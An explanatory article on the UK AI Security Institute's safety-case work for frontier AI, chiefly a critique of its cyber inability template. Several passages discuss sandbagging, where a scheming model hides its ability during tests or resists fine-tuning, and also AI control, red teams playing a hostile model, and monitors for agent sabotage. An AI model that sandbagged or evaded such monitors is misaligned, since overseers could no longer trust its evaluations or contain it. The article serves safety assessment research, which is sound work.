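# The UK AI Security Institute's work on safety cases for frontier AI

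## What is a safety case, and why did the UK institute begin writing them?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British industry has relied on safety cases for decades, first in nuclear power and later in fields such as defence and aviation. Since 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied how developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could write them. AISI has published one template, several sketches and a paper on how developers could use safety cases. This work is preparatory, and AISI acknowledged on its blog in February 2025 that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier systems, because nobody yet knows how to argue robustly that such a system is safe.

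AISI took its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. In Defence Standard 00-56, which sets requirements for managing safety in defence systems, the ministry asks for "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". A safety case for a chatbot that answers questions in a browser therefore does not carry over to the same model once it can run code on a company's servers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that the reader of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

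Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique by safety and law researchers at York. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for each product. Buhl and colleagues explain that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their own systems as a whole. A safety case makes the company responsible for that assessment. Engineers in these industries start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they take the system out of service.

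Safety cases had a long history before AISI adopted them, but their effectiveness is hard to judge. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that little empirical evidence exists and the nature of risk makes it difficult to produce. Critics have long warned that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and to review. Engineers call bad ones "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues apply to documents that merely rubber-stamp a safety argument.

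### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a cook has invited a guest with a nut allergy. The top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that tonight's dinner is safe for this guest. The evidence is that none of the labels on the packets used in the dish lists nuts. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Only nuts in the food could set off the allergy, and everything in the dish came from a labelled packet, so if no label lists nuts, the dish is safe for the guest.

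A defeater is a stated reason why a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is sound. Suppose a cook claims that a dinner is safe for a guest with a nut allergy because none of the ingredient labels list nuts. If the cook chopped walnuts on the same board that morning, the labels are still accurate, but the dinner could put the guest in hospital. The cook must then either answer the defeater, perhaps by showing that the board has been through the dishwasher since, or withdraw the claim. Test results for an AI model can likewise be accurate while the claim of safety is false, for instance because the testers never drew out the model's best performance.

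Buhl and colleagues illustrate the same parts with an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone can use with a free online account. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, meaning that its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm even if it tries. The imagined evidence includes evaluation results, a report by outside red-teamers (people whose job is to attack the system) and a forecast of how far users could improve the model after its release. The developer leaves a margin for a year of expected progress in the software and prompts around the model, plus some additional training. Once actual progress has used up that margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

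The figure of one in ten million is only an illustration. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 per cent per deployment window as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If the window lasts a year, that is ten thousand times as much risk. The comparison is rough because the two papers define the bad outcome differently, but it shows how much the standard a safety case must meet depends on how its author words the top-level claim. AISI counts the wording of that claim among its open questions.

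Claims also differ in form. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between claims that assert safety directly, claims that hold only under stated constraints, and claims that rest on what the system can do. When a claim depends on constraints, someone has to monitor whether they are being met.

Safety engineers usually draw these arguments as diagrams, and two notations are common. Claims Arguments Evidence has separate nodes for claims, arguments and evidence, and an argument node explains why the evidence or smaller claims below it support the claim above. In Goal Structuring Notation, claims are called "goals" and the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones is called a "strategy". Clymer and colleagues chose this notation because it follows UK standards, and they draw goals as rectangles and strategies as parallelograms in a kind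 of flow chart. The notation also has separate symbols for context and assumptions. A chart of the dinner would therefore put "this guest, tonight" in its own box, whereas the simpler form of Claims Arguments Evidence would leave it in the wording of the claim.

The shapes used in a safety case diagram matter less than whether the author writes down the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues object that one Claims Arguments Evidence diagram in AISI's first template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

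### A research body without a regulator's powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave the institute the jobs of evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out basic research on their safety, and helping companies, governments and the public exchange information. The department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

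AISI has grown since then, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding per financial year and access to leading models before their release. But it still has no legal right to that access. In October 2026, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* reported that AISI had "once again" received major US models ahead of release, which implies that for a time it had not. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that the government's new plans for AI security contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

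*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposes that a separate regulator, rather than AISI, have the power to demand independent verification of safety claims and prohibit deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence.

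In the usual procedure, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, a developer writes a safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. AISI is currently outside this procedure. It cannot demand a safety case from a developer or block a release because the case is poor, but it can work out what a good one might contain, publish the result and help companies that want help.

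The institute changed its name on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government explained in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that the work "won't change".

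The safety case programme had begun with a different worry, that people might lose control of an AI system, and the press release left room for doubt about whether this still counted as security. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. AISI published a sketch about alignment, the problem of making a model reliably behave as its developers intend, less than three months after the change of name.

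### Safety frameworks

When AISI began this work, developers were already writing safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities trigger which precautions. A framework typically names some dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and explains how the company will measure them and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. It covers all of the company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system in one setting.

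Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Buhl and colleagues counted four that October. By February 2025 the total was "over 11", according to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post on AISI's blog by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), although four more companies had joined the Seoul pledge by then. Most of the frameworks therefore appeared between October 2024 and February 2025.

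Buhl and colleagues insist that to make a safety case, a developer must not only follow its own framework but also justify it, by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to release in the chosen way. If the cook's house has a rule to read every label, proof that the cook obeyed it doesn't show that the rule was good enough, and the walnuts on the chopping board suggest that it was not.

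Safety cases could also make frameworks more flexible. A company cannot easily specify years ahead which safeguards a future model will need. It can instead promise that its safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, then use a safety case to show this for each model. Because such a promise names no specific safeguards, outsiders can hold the company accountable only for the quality of its argument, which makes a competent reviewer more important.

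### The founding post

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced the programme in a blog post, *Safety cases at AISI*, which the blog's index dates to 23 August 2024. Some later citations date it to March 2024, but that cannot be right, because Irving mentions a policy that Google DeepMind first published in May 2024.

Irving argued that existing models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to support a claim that those risks were absent. Much more capable models might need different arguments and evidence. He thought it was impossible to write full safety cases for such models in 2024, but he wanted to begin "significantly ahead" of the time when anyone could. Early sketches would show which evidence was missing for each safety method, so researchers could decide what to work on first.

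The plan depends on how much of the early work remains useful. Irving acknowledged that experience with safety cases for weaker models would be "helpful but insufficient", since many details would differ. But he expected many lessons from sketches for stronger, hypothetical models to transfer even if the details of the safety methods changed. He offered no evidence for this, and could hardly have had any in 2024. It is easier to accept his more modest point that when a sketch breaks down at a particular step, researchers learn where the difficulty lies, even if no one ever uses the rest.

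AISI intended to act as a hub for this research and to combine three activities:

- direct research on how to structure safety cases, with sketches for a variety of safety methods;
- collaboration and discussion with AI companies, civil society organisations and research labs;
- informal evaluation and red teaming of the sketches, to find their limitations.

Irving expected the finished arguments to draw on many kinds of evidence, including experiments, mathematics, and facts about how the AI company is organised and the setting in which people use the model. He also counted a failed attempt to break a safety measure as evidence, if someone could show that the attackers were capable and had a reason to try hard.

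His most distinctive choice was to favour detail over generality, even if that meant guessing, because readers can check a specific argument for holes much more easily than a general one. One of his examples was AI control, meaning measures that contain a model even if it tries to do harm. A red team might play the hostile model and try to defeat those measures. The result means little until the author specifies where the model runs, which control mechanisms surround it and what the red team may do, including whether it may keep trying jailbreaks until one works. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was another example. A developer might use it only to detect misalignment, in which case the argument needs evidence that the detector is accurate. Using it to remove misalignment calls for a different argument.

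The cost of guessed details is narrow application. Irving contrasted his sketches with the templates that researchers had written for autonomous systems, which apply more widely, and he expected a combination of the two to work best. AISI's publications use both forms, and the difference between them and a full safety case is important for reading everything that follows:

| Form | What the author provides | What is still missing |
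|---|---|---|
| Sketch | A best guess at the argument for one hypothetical system | Real results, since the author assumes some of the evidence |
| Template | A rough argument with blanks | The details and evidence for a particular system |
| Full safety case | A complete argument and its evidence for a real system in a real setting | Nothing that the decision-maker needs |

A safety case sketch outlines a possible argument that nobody has yet put into practice, on the assumption that the evidence will be favourable. A safety case template is a form with spaces for the particular risk, the AI system and the conditions in which it will be used.

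Even a completed template may cover only part of what a safety case needs. When AISI released its first template, it called it a "proof of concept" that dealt with a subset of the relevant arguments. AISI said a full safety case for a current system would also have to show, for example, that the company has a suitable safety culture and staff with the right training.

Irving's post named three outside partners. Apollo Research would work on evaluations based on interpretability, Redwood Research on AI control and the threats it has to withstand, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence. Irving also mentioned, without naming them, two frontier AI labs and an organisation working on automated AI safety. He welcomed the fact that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for more capable models. Marie Buhl, who was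 first author on the Centre for the Governance of AI's October 2024 paper, was writing for AISI by February 2025.

### Four kinds of argument and the publications since 2024

Much of AISI's later work builds on a classification that Clymer and colleagues had published in March 2024, five months before Irving's post. They sorted the arguments that a developer could make into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
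- **Control:** the system could not cause the harm while the existing control measures are in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system might be able to cause the harm but will not, because it robustly behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the system poses no catastrophic risk.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their systems became more powerful. Inability is the simplest argument to make, but it stops working once a model has the dangerous ability. The later kinds of argument can in principle apply to stronger systems, but the researchers thought these would probably need fundamental research advances. The researchers also rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, and none earned full marks on all three.

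AISI's publications have followed roughly the same order. The founding post announced a focus on loss of control and autonomy, but the first template dealt with models that could not yet carry out cyber-attacks. Work on control and alignment came next. None of the publications makes deference its main argument. The dates in the table below come from AISI's *Safety Cases* page, except for the founding post, which appeared only on the blog. AISI announced two of the papers on the blog before the dates listed.

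| Date | Publication | Form and main argument |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2024 | *Safety cases at AISI* | Founding post |
| 12 December 2024 (blog: 14 November) | *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* | Template; inability |
| 28 January 2025 | *A sketch of an AI control safety case* | Sketch; control |
| 10 February 2025 | *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* | Paper on how developers could use safety cases |
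| 6 May 2025 | *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | Sketch; trustworthiness |
| 5 June 2025 (blog: 29 May) | *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* | Worked example; closest to control |

AISI appears to have published nothing further under the label of safety cases since June 2025. A year later, its publication list still showed 5 June 2025 as the latest date under that label, and its blog index, which runs to 26 October 2026, has no post with the label after 10 February 2025. Later work on safety cases could be filed under another label, as the misuse example was when the blog put it under "Red Team". AISI has continued to research the components of safety cases. In December 2025, for example, it reported on an adversarial test of systems that monitor AI coding agents for sabotage, which is the kind of evidence that a control argument needs.

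## How does the cyber inability template argue that a model is safe?

AISI's first template shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) starts with the claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. It divides this into narrower claims until it reaches one that a test result can support directly, for example that the model scored no higher than a junior security professional on a set of hacking exercises. If every step holds, a low score supports the first claim.

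Three of the seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at AISI. They chose cyber risk because researchers already understood fairly well how attacks lead to harm. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest kind, and because developers were already relying on it, often implicitly, to assure people their models were safe.

The template's most detailed risk model concerns a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The developer has to show that the AI model cannot "uplift" this non-expert, which in the template means making them as capable as an attacker of a higher grade.

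### Decomposition and substitution

Two kinds of step connect most of the claims. One is decomposition, which breaks a claim into claims about its parts. For example, a dinner is safe for a guest with a nut allergy if the starter, the main course and the dessert are each safe. This only works if the guest eats nothing else, so the author writes that assumption down as a side-claim.

Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to check. The template replaces the claim that a model is bad at discovering vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of discovery exercises. This step relies on a side-claim that the exercises and the test conditions represent the real world.

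Both steps come from *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014), which derives a set of standard blocks from the structure of real cases. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments, uses the blocks more strictly. According to a summary by SRI, an American research institute, the smaller claims and the side-claim should together entail the larger claim. This test is useful even for authors who have not adopted the method. If all the smaller claims could be true while the larger one is false, the argument has a gap. Several steps in the cyber template have such a gap.

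### An objective without a number

The full safety case aims to show that the system poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Goemans and colleagues treat this objective as out of scope and include it to show where the cyber argument would fit. They split risk into domains such as cyber, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer would have to show that the list covers every major domain. Goemans and colleagues expect most developers to do this using either assessments by governments and other outsiders or standard methods of hazard analysis.

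The developer would also have to show that the total risk is acceptable, because risks that are each acceptable alone may not be acceptable together. Suppose a company's board would accept a one in a thousand chance of disaster per year, and three domains each come to just under that. The total is close to three in a thousand. The template makes the acceptable total an explicit claim at this level, so the developer at least has to defend it. But when Goemans and colleagues explain how to divide cyber risk into risk models, they assume in a footnote that acceptable risks add up to an acceptable whole. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Journey to ALARP* (2019), guidance on keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", tells safety managers to review both individual and cumulative risk routinely.

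The template sets no number for "unacceptable" risk. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one for frontier AI. Connecting test scores to a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour that the field did not have. They concede that a threshold in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but consider it the most "intellectually honest" option. The acceptable level of risk also depends on the system's benefits, and they leave that judgement to someone outside the safety case.

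*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the AI Security Institute's blog post accompanying the paper, sets no thresholds either. It refers to an agreement in Seoul under which several countries, including the UK, would develop thresholds together.

A year later, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) set out a method for estimating risk numerically. The method first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, including how many there are and how often each one attacks. Experts then estimate how much a given result, such as a benchmark score, should change each factor. People can add up and dispute the resulting figures. But the link between a test score and real risk still rests on expert judgement, so the reason for caution in 2024 still applies.

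### Conventional and novel attacks

The first part of the cyber claim is that the system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods "in any realistic setting", even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Conventional attacks use techniques that experts understand well and currently observe, while novel attacks would use unknown methods and depend on AI capabilities that were speculative in 2024. A developer can list the conventional attacks that matter and test a model on them, but can't do this for novel attacks because their methods are unknown.

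For novel attacks the template therefore relies on what the developer does after release. It asks for evidence of the following:

- adequate monitoring of the system, its downstream uses and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government and from groups that share information about threats;
- a protocol for revising the safety case when the threats change;
- an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly.

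Goemans and colleagues state two defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail. First, harm could come faster than anyone can notice and respond, especially with an openly released model, since a developer cannot recall the copies. Second, developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a product. A full safety case would have to answer both, but the template doesn't attempt to.

The claim that there is no risk of a new kind of attack is the weakest branch of the argument. Monitoring can limit the damage from such an attack, but it cannot support this claim, because it cannot detect an attack until somebody attempts it. Feakins and colleagues also complained that the diagram attaches evidence to this claim without an argument in between.

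Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in the missing argument with hypothetical details in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. In their example, monitors detect any novel attack within one day, and the developer revises the safety case within five days and takes the system offline within one more day. The developer argues that a week is fast enough because no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection, and infers that an AI-enabled attack would not either.

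Writing the steps down makes the problems easier to see. The claim is now that harm would be limited, which is weaker than a claim of no risk. The historical figure leaves out losses before detection, and past attacks are a poor guide to attacks that are by definition unlike them. Barrett and colleagues add that attackers try to avoid detection and sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices. Staff might also ignore the emergency protocol under pressure.

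They found another difficulty that better monitoring wouldn't remove. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer should assess the resulting risk, but nobody can do this convincingly for an attack whose nature is unknown. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience instead.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of the argument for the week-long timetable. The argument has seven parts, all of which must hold: the three claims about timing, an assumption behind the evidence for each, and the assumption that there is no delay between the steps. If the parts are independent and each has probability *p*, the probability of the whole is *p*⁷, so *p* has to be about 99.3 per cent for the whole to reach 95 per cent. A more cautious method, which adds up the probabilities that each part is false, gives almost the same answer.

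The assumption of independence is doubtful because all three steps may depend on the same team and budget. The method also penalises a more thorough argument for having more parts. Still, 99.3 per cent is a high level of confidence to require in a forecast that executives will switch off a profitable product within a day.

### Choosing the easiest risk models

The branch on conventional attacks is more developed. It divides into risk models, each with a threat actor, a method of attack and a target. Goemans and colleagues arrange threat actors in seven grades:

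| Grade | Description | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical or security skills, such as a disgruntled worker | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill but little or no knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience, or a less skilled hacker for hire | Up to $1,000; several weeks |
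| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of professional experience | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Named but not defined | Not given |
| Moderately resourced nation state | Many specialists; includes commercial intrusion companies | $1–10 million; several months |
| Well-resourced nation state | Specialists in every field, with state infrastructure | $10 million to $1 billion; years |

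Some of these grades correspond to levels in a RAND study of how to protect AI models from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later reused that study's framework to match protections to five levels of attacker. The scale therefore has a basis in security research, although it was originally meant to describe people who might steal a model rather than people a model might help.

The first four grades have the same budget and differ mainly in skill, so uplift in the template means a jump in skill. This definition misses some ways of making an attacker more dangerous. If a model lets the data analyst attack fifty water companies instead of one, without improving their skill, that doesn't count as uplift. A model also can't uplift a well-resourced nation state, because there is no higher grade to reach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates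 three effects: attacks become more likely to succeed, attackers can launch more of them, and attackers can reach larger and better defended victims. Goemans and colleagues noticed the problem with volume and listed it as a question for further research.

Under the template, the developer should identify the risk models that would be unacceptable and test at least the "easiest", meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that if the system cannot enable these basic scenarios, serious concern in the others is unlikely. The developer should justify the selection with published risk modelling or have outsiders validate it. The stated defeater is that governments may keep some attack methods secret for national security, so the developer might never hear of them. Working with national cybersecurity authorities may help.

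This shortcut saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. A model can write fluent, personalised messages and still be very bad at finding flaws in software. Its failure on software exercises would be weak evidence of how useful it is in a phishing campaign. The template lists phishing as a separate method of attack, so a careful developer would test for it, but the developer would have to notice that tasks from different methods can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty.

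Stronger attackers can also get more out of the same model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a nation state may train a model on private data about vulnerabilities that the evaluators lack. The model may therefore fail to help a data analyst with an easy attack but still help a government with a hard one. To rule this out, the developer must also claim that no stronger attacker could raise the model's performance enough to matter.

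### Turning a risk model into exercises

Developers cannot safely test this ability by having a data analyst attack a real power grid, so the template uses proxy tasks, which are exercises that testers can run safely and whose results should track the real ability. For the data analyst, it uses two sets of "capture-the-flag" exercises, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the model has to use security skills to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. The discovery exercises range from recognising a known weakness to finding ones that existing tools would miss.

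Testers can grade these exercises automatically, because a model either finds the hidden text or does not. But a model that gets most of the way scores zero, even though its partial progress might be all the help a person needs.

Each set of exercises has a threshold tied to a grade of attacker. The model must not bring the data analyst up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues think experiments are the best way to find out, but volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. Expert estimates can supplement the experiments, as can studies of how well people predict whether test results will carry over to new conditions.

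The template lists two defeaters for this stage. Evaluators may choose exercises on which the model does badly, perhaps because the company wants to release it. A combined score may also fail to capture the full range of the model's real-world ability, because skills can interact. Outside validation of the exercises, or adherence to a common standard for them, would partly address these doubts.

A broader objection is that even perfect exercises measure ability, not risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that evaluators must also consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. In their case study, models used as cybersecurity assistants usually complied with requests and were moderately accurate, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because the help offered limited operational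 advantages.

The objection weakens an inability argument less than other uses of the same tests, because attackers cannot use an ability the model lacks, however eager they are. The objection matters more after a model crosses a threshold, because a high score alone does not prove that the risk is unacceptable.

### Test results that understate ability

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to run the exercises. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt them with the model's help in a chat window. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works alone as an agent. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person may give the model hints or adjust the software around it. Human uplift experiments resemble how most people would use the model, but they are expensive and hard to do well. The automated evaluations cover cases where an attacker with some technical skill builds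 an agent that is more capable than the attacker working with a chatbot. The developer chooses a combination that suits the risk model and supports the choice with expert advice.

A test result can directly support the next claim, that in the automated test with human oversight, the system "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". A second review checks for errors in running the test or interpreting the result. The claim's wording leaves a small gap, because a model that exactly matches the apprentice satisfies it, even though the template's definition of uplift includes bringing a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

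An accurate score is still misleading if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. The template considers two reasons this might happen. The ordinary one is weak elicitation, which the template calls "prosaic underelicitation". The effort needed depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is a data analyst, but more sophisticated attackers require more. At the most demanding standard, testers refine the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). They stop when they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement.

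The developer can support the claim of good elicitation with a documented procedure, an independent review of the transcripts, adherence to outside guidelines and audits of its quality management. Evaluators should also watch public leaderboards for new techniques. The defeaters are that people may hide their improvements and that attackers may have better training examples, as with the nation state's private data. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds for both problems, so that the model would stay below the dangerous level even after some unexpected improvement.

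The other reason is sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms. The template's main evidence against it comes from fine-tuning the model on successful examples. The template argues that a scheming model could not resist this training without a sudden, large jump in capabilities, and that a developer could look for such jumps by tracking how a family of models improves with scale. The defeater is that such a jump might happen. Fine-tuning could also fail even if the model isn't scheming, because the examples may not suit the model or the training may not generalise to new exercises.

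In 2024, the cyber inability template described frontier models as very unlikely to be able to deceive evaluators by hiding an ability during a test. It also described this problem as less relevant to a case about misuse alone. The second point is only partly reassuring, because a hidden ability makes the low score wrong whether the later danger comes from the model or from a person using it.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely the template's eight defeaters are to hold. They asked 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to play experts in various fields and revise their forecasts over several rounds. The estimates for seven defeaters lay between 62 and 73 per cent. The estimate for the eighth, that a model schemes its way past fine-tuning, was 19 per cent. These figures are weak evidence because copies of one model can easily share the same mistake, even though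 the panel's answers varied little from run to run.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a developer has 100 exercises in discovering vulnerabilities and 100 in exploiting them. It measures how many exercises non-experts and apprentices can solve, then tests its model with increasing effort. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Test subject | Discovery | Exploitation | Does "cannot uplift" stand? |
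|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-experts with internet search | 10 | 5 | Baseline |
| Cybersecurity apprentices with internet search | 40 | 30 | Threshold |
| Model with plain prompts | 22 | 12 | Yes, if elicitation was adequate |
| Same model with refined prompts | 43 | 24 | Doubtful |
| Same model with tools and agent software | 58 | 37 | No |

With plain prompts, the model performs much worse than the apprentices on both sets. If a reviewer finds no errors, and the developer can show that a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks would not get better performance from the model, the claim that it "cannot uplift" this attacker holds. The developer can then move on to the next risk model.

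With refined prompts, the model outperforms the apprentices in discovery but not in exploitation. The template does not make clear what this result implies. Goemans and colleagues call the exercises adequate if failure to pass the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This could mean that failing one suite is enough to rule out the risk, since the attack requires both skills. But the data analyst might get help with exploitation elsewhere, so it is safer to require that the model stay below both thresholds.

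With tools and agent software, the model passes both. The earlier scores were accurate, but the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability. The template assumes the data analyst can use commercial models and basic AI-enabled tools, so the better scores count if the agent software is easy to get. The claim that the model cannot uplift the data analyst is then false. The argument requires every risk model to be harmless, so the claim about conventional attacks also fails, and the cyber claim loses its support.

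The claim about this attacker would have held if the scores had risen only after expensive fine-tuning on private data, which a data analyst could not do. The developer would still have to consider the higher scores in another risk model, because a nation state could do that fine-tuning.

In discovery, better elicitation raised the model's score from 22 to 58, a factor of about 2.6. A conservative threshold would have allowed for a gain of that size only if the developer had lowered it from 40 to about 15. Non-experts with a search engine already solve 10, so a model could hardly be useful without failing the test. The developer also has to guess the size of the gain in advance.

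The AI Security Institute considered the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It wrote that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the thresholds, because doubts about the exercises, the thresholds and possible sandbagging then matter more. A developer would then need further arguments, such as one about safeguards, although these would usually still rely on some claims about what the model cannot do.

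### Claims of completeness

A decomposition can fail because the author has left a part out. The template therefore has a side-claim at each level saying that the breakdown is complete or the choice adequate. The support for these claims varies a lot:

| What the developer claims | Support in the template |
|---|---|
| The risk domains cover all major risks, and the total is acceptable | Outside assessments or standard hazard analysis |
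| Conventional and novel attacks cover all cyberattacks | None; the authors consider it true by logic |
| The selection of risk models is justified | Published risk modelling or outside validation |
| The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate | Further claims about each |
| Nothing else about the proxy tasks matters | None; assumed |
| The test set-ups suit the risk model | Expert advice |
| The testers drew out the model's ability | Further claims about weak elicitation and sandbagging |
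| There is no other important source of understated ability | None; assumed |

Three of the eight claims have no supporting evidence. Goemans and colleagues say that conventional and novel attacks are opposites and so together cover everything, but their definitions leave some attacks out. They define a conventional attack as one whose techniques experts understand well and currently observe, and a novel attack as one that uses unknown methods and speculative AI capabilities. A technique that experts have seen but do not yet understand well fits neither definition. They could fix this by defining "novel" as "not conventional", but the argument would then rely on the monitoring to cover the attacks this adds to the "novel" category.

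The template assumes that only the choice of proxy tasks and the thresholds matter, but the number of attempts might matter too. A real attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a model that solves a task on one attempt in fifty may be useful to a patient criminal even if it fails a test that allows a single attempt. A developer could account for this when setting the threshold, but the template doesn't require it.

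The assumption about understated ability also doesn't cover techniques invented after release. The template defines weak elicitation as effort that falls short of what the attacker could "reasonably" be expected to manage. If someone invents a much better technique a month after release, the testers did nothing wrong and the model hid nothing, but an attacker could still get more out of the model than the test showed. Monitoring leaderboards would reveal the new technique only after its inventor had published it.

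Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases and include it in their questions for further research. The problem is harder for a general-purpose model than for a machine with a fixed job, because users can ask the model to do almost anything and nobody fully understands how it works inside.

### Why the authors called it a proof of concept

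Goemans and colleagues wanted to show that such a safety case could be viable in principle, but they admitted significant uncertainty about the details. They thought some of their claims might turn out to be false in practice, which would invalidate the conclusion, and they wrote that the template does not guarantee safety. They also did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for a frontier model.

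The template also covers only the decision to deploy a model, although they expected that companies would later need safety cases for decisions about whether to start or continue training. It deals with people who use a model to attack, and leaves attacks that a model might initiate itself to later work. It also treats every claim as either true or false, so a developer can't record being fairly sure of one claim and very unsure of another.

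"Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument" defended publishing an imperfect argument because developers were already relying on it without writing it down. A company that released a model after reassuring test results was assuming that the exercises represented real attacks and that the testers had tried hard enough. Stating these assumptions lets critics say which one is wrong. The AI Security Institute reported that discussions of the paper had already revealed many such disagreements, and it asked organisations to start applying templates like this one to real systems.

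## Does the cyber inability argument still hold for the models of 2026?

A developer can no longer make the cyber inability argument for the strongest models of 2026. The template depends on the model scoring no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice, even after testers have tried hard to draw out its ability. The leading models did far better than that when AISI tested them in 2026.

AISI divides its capture-the-flag exercises into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The template uses the same names for grades of attacker. AISI's April 2026 blog post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reports that the model, which Anthropic had announced that month, succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

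Under the template, evaluators should measure how many exercises real apprentices solve. The post doesn't give this figure, and the label on an exercise is not a measured threshold. But a model that usually solves exercises meant for experts is very unlikely to score below apprentices on the same set.

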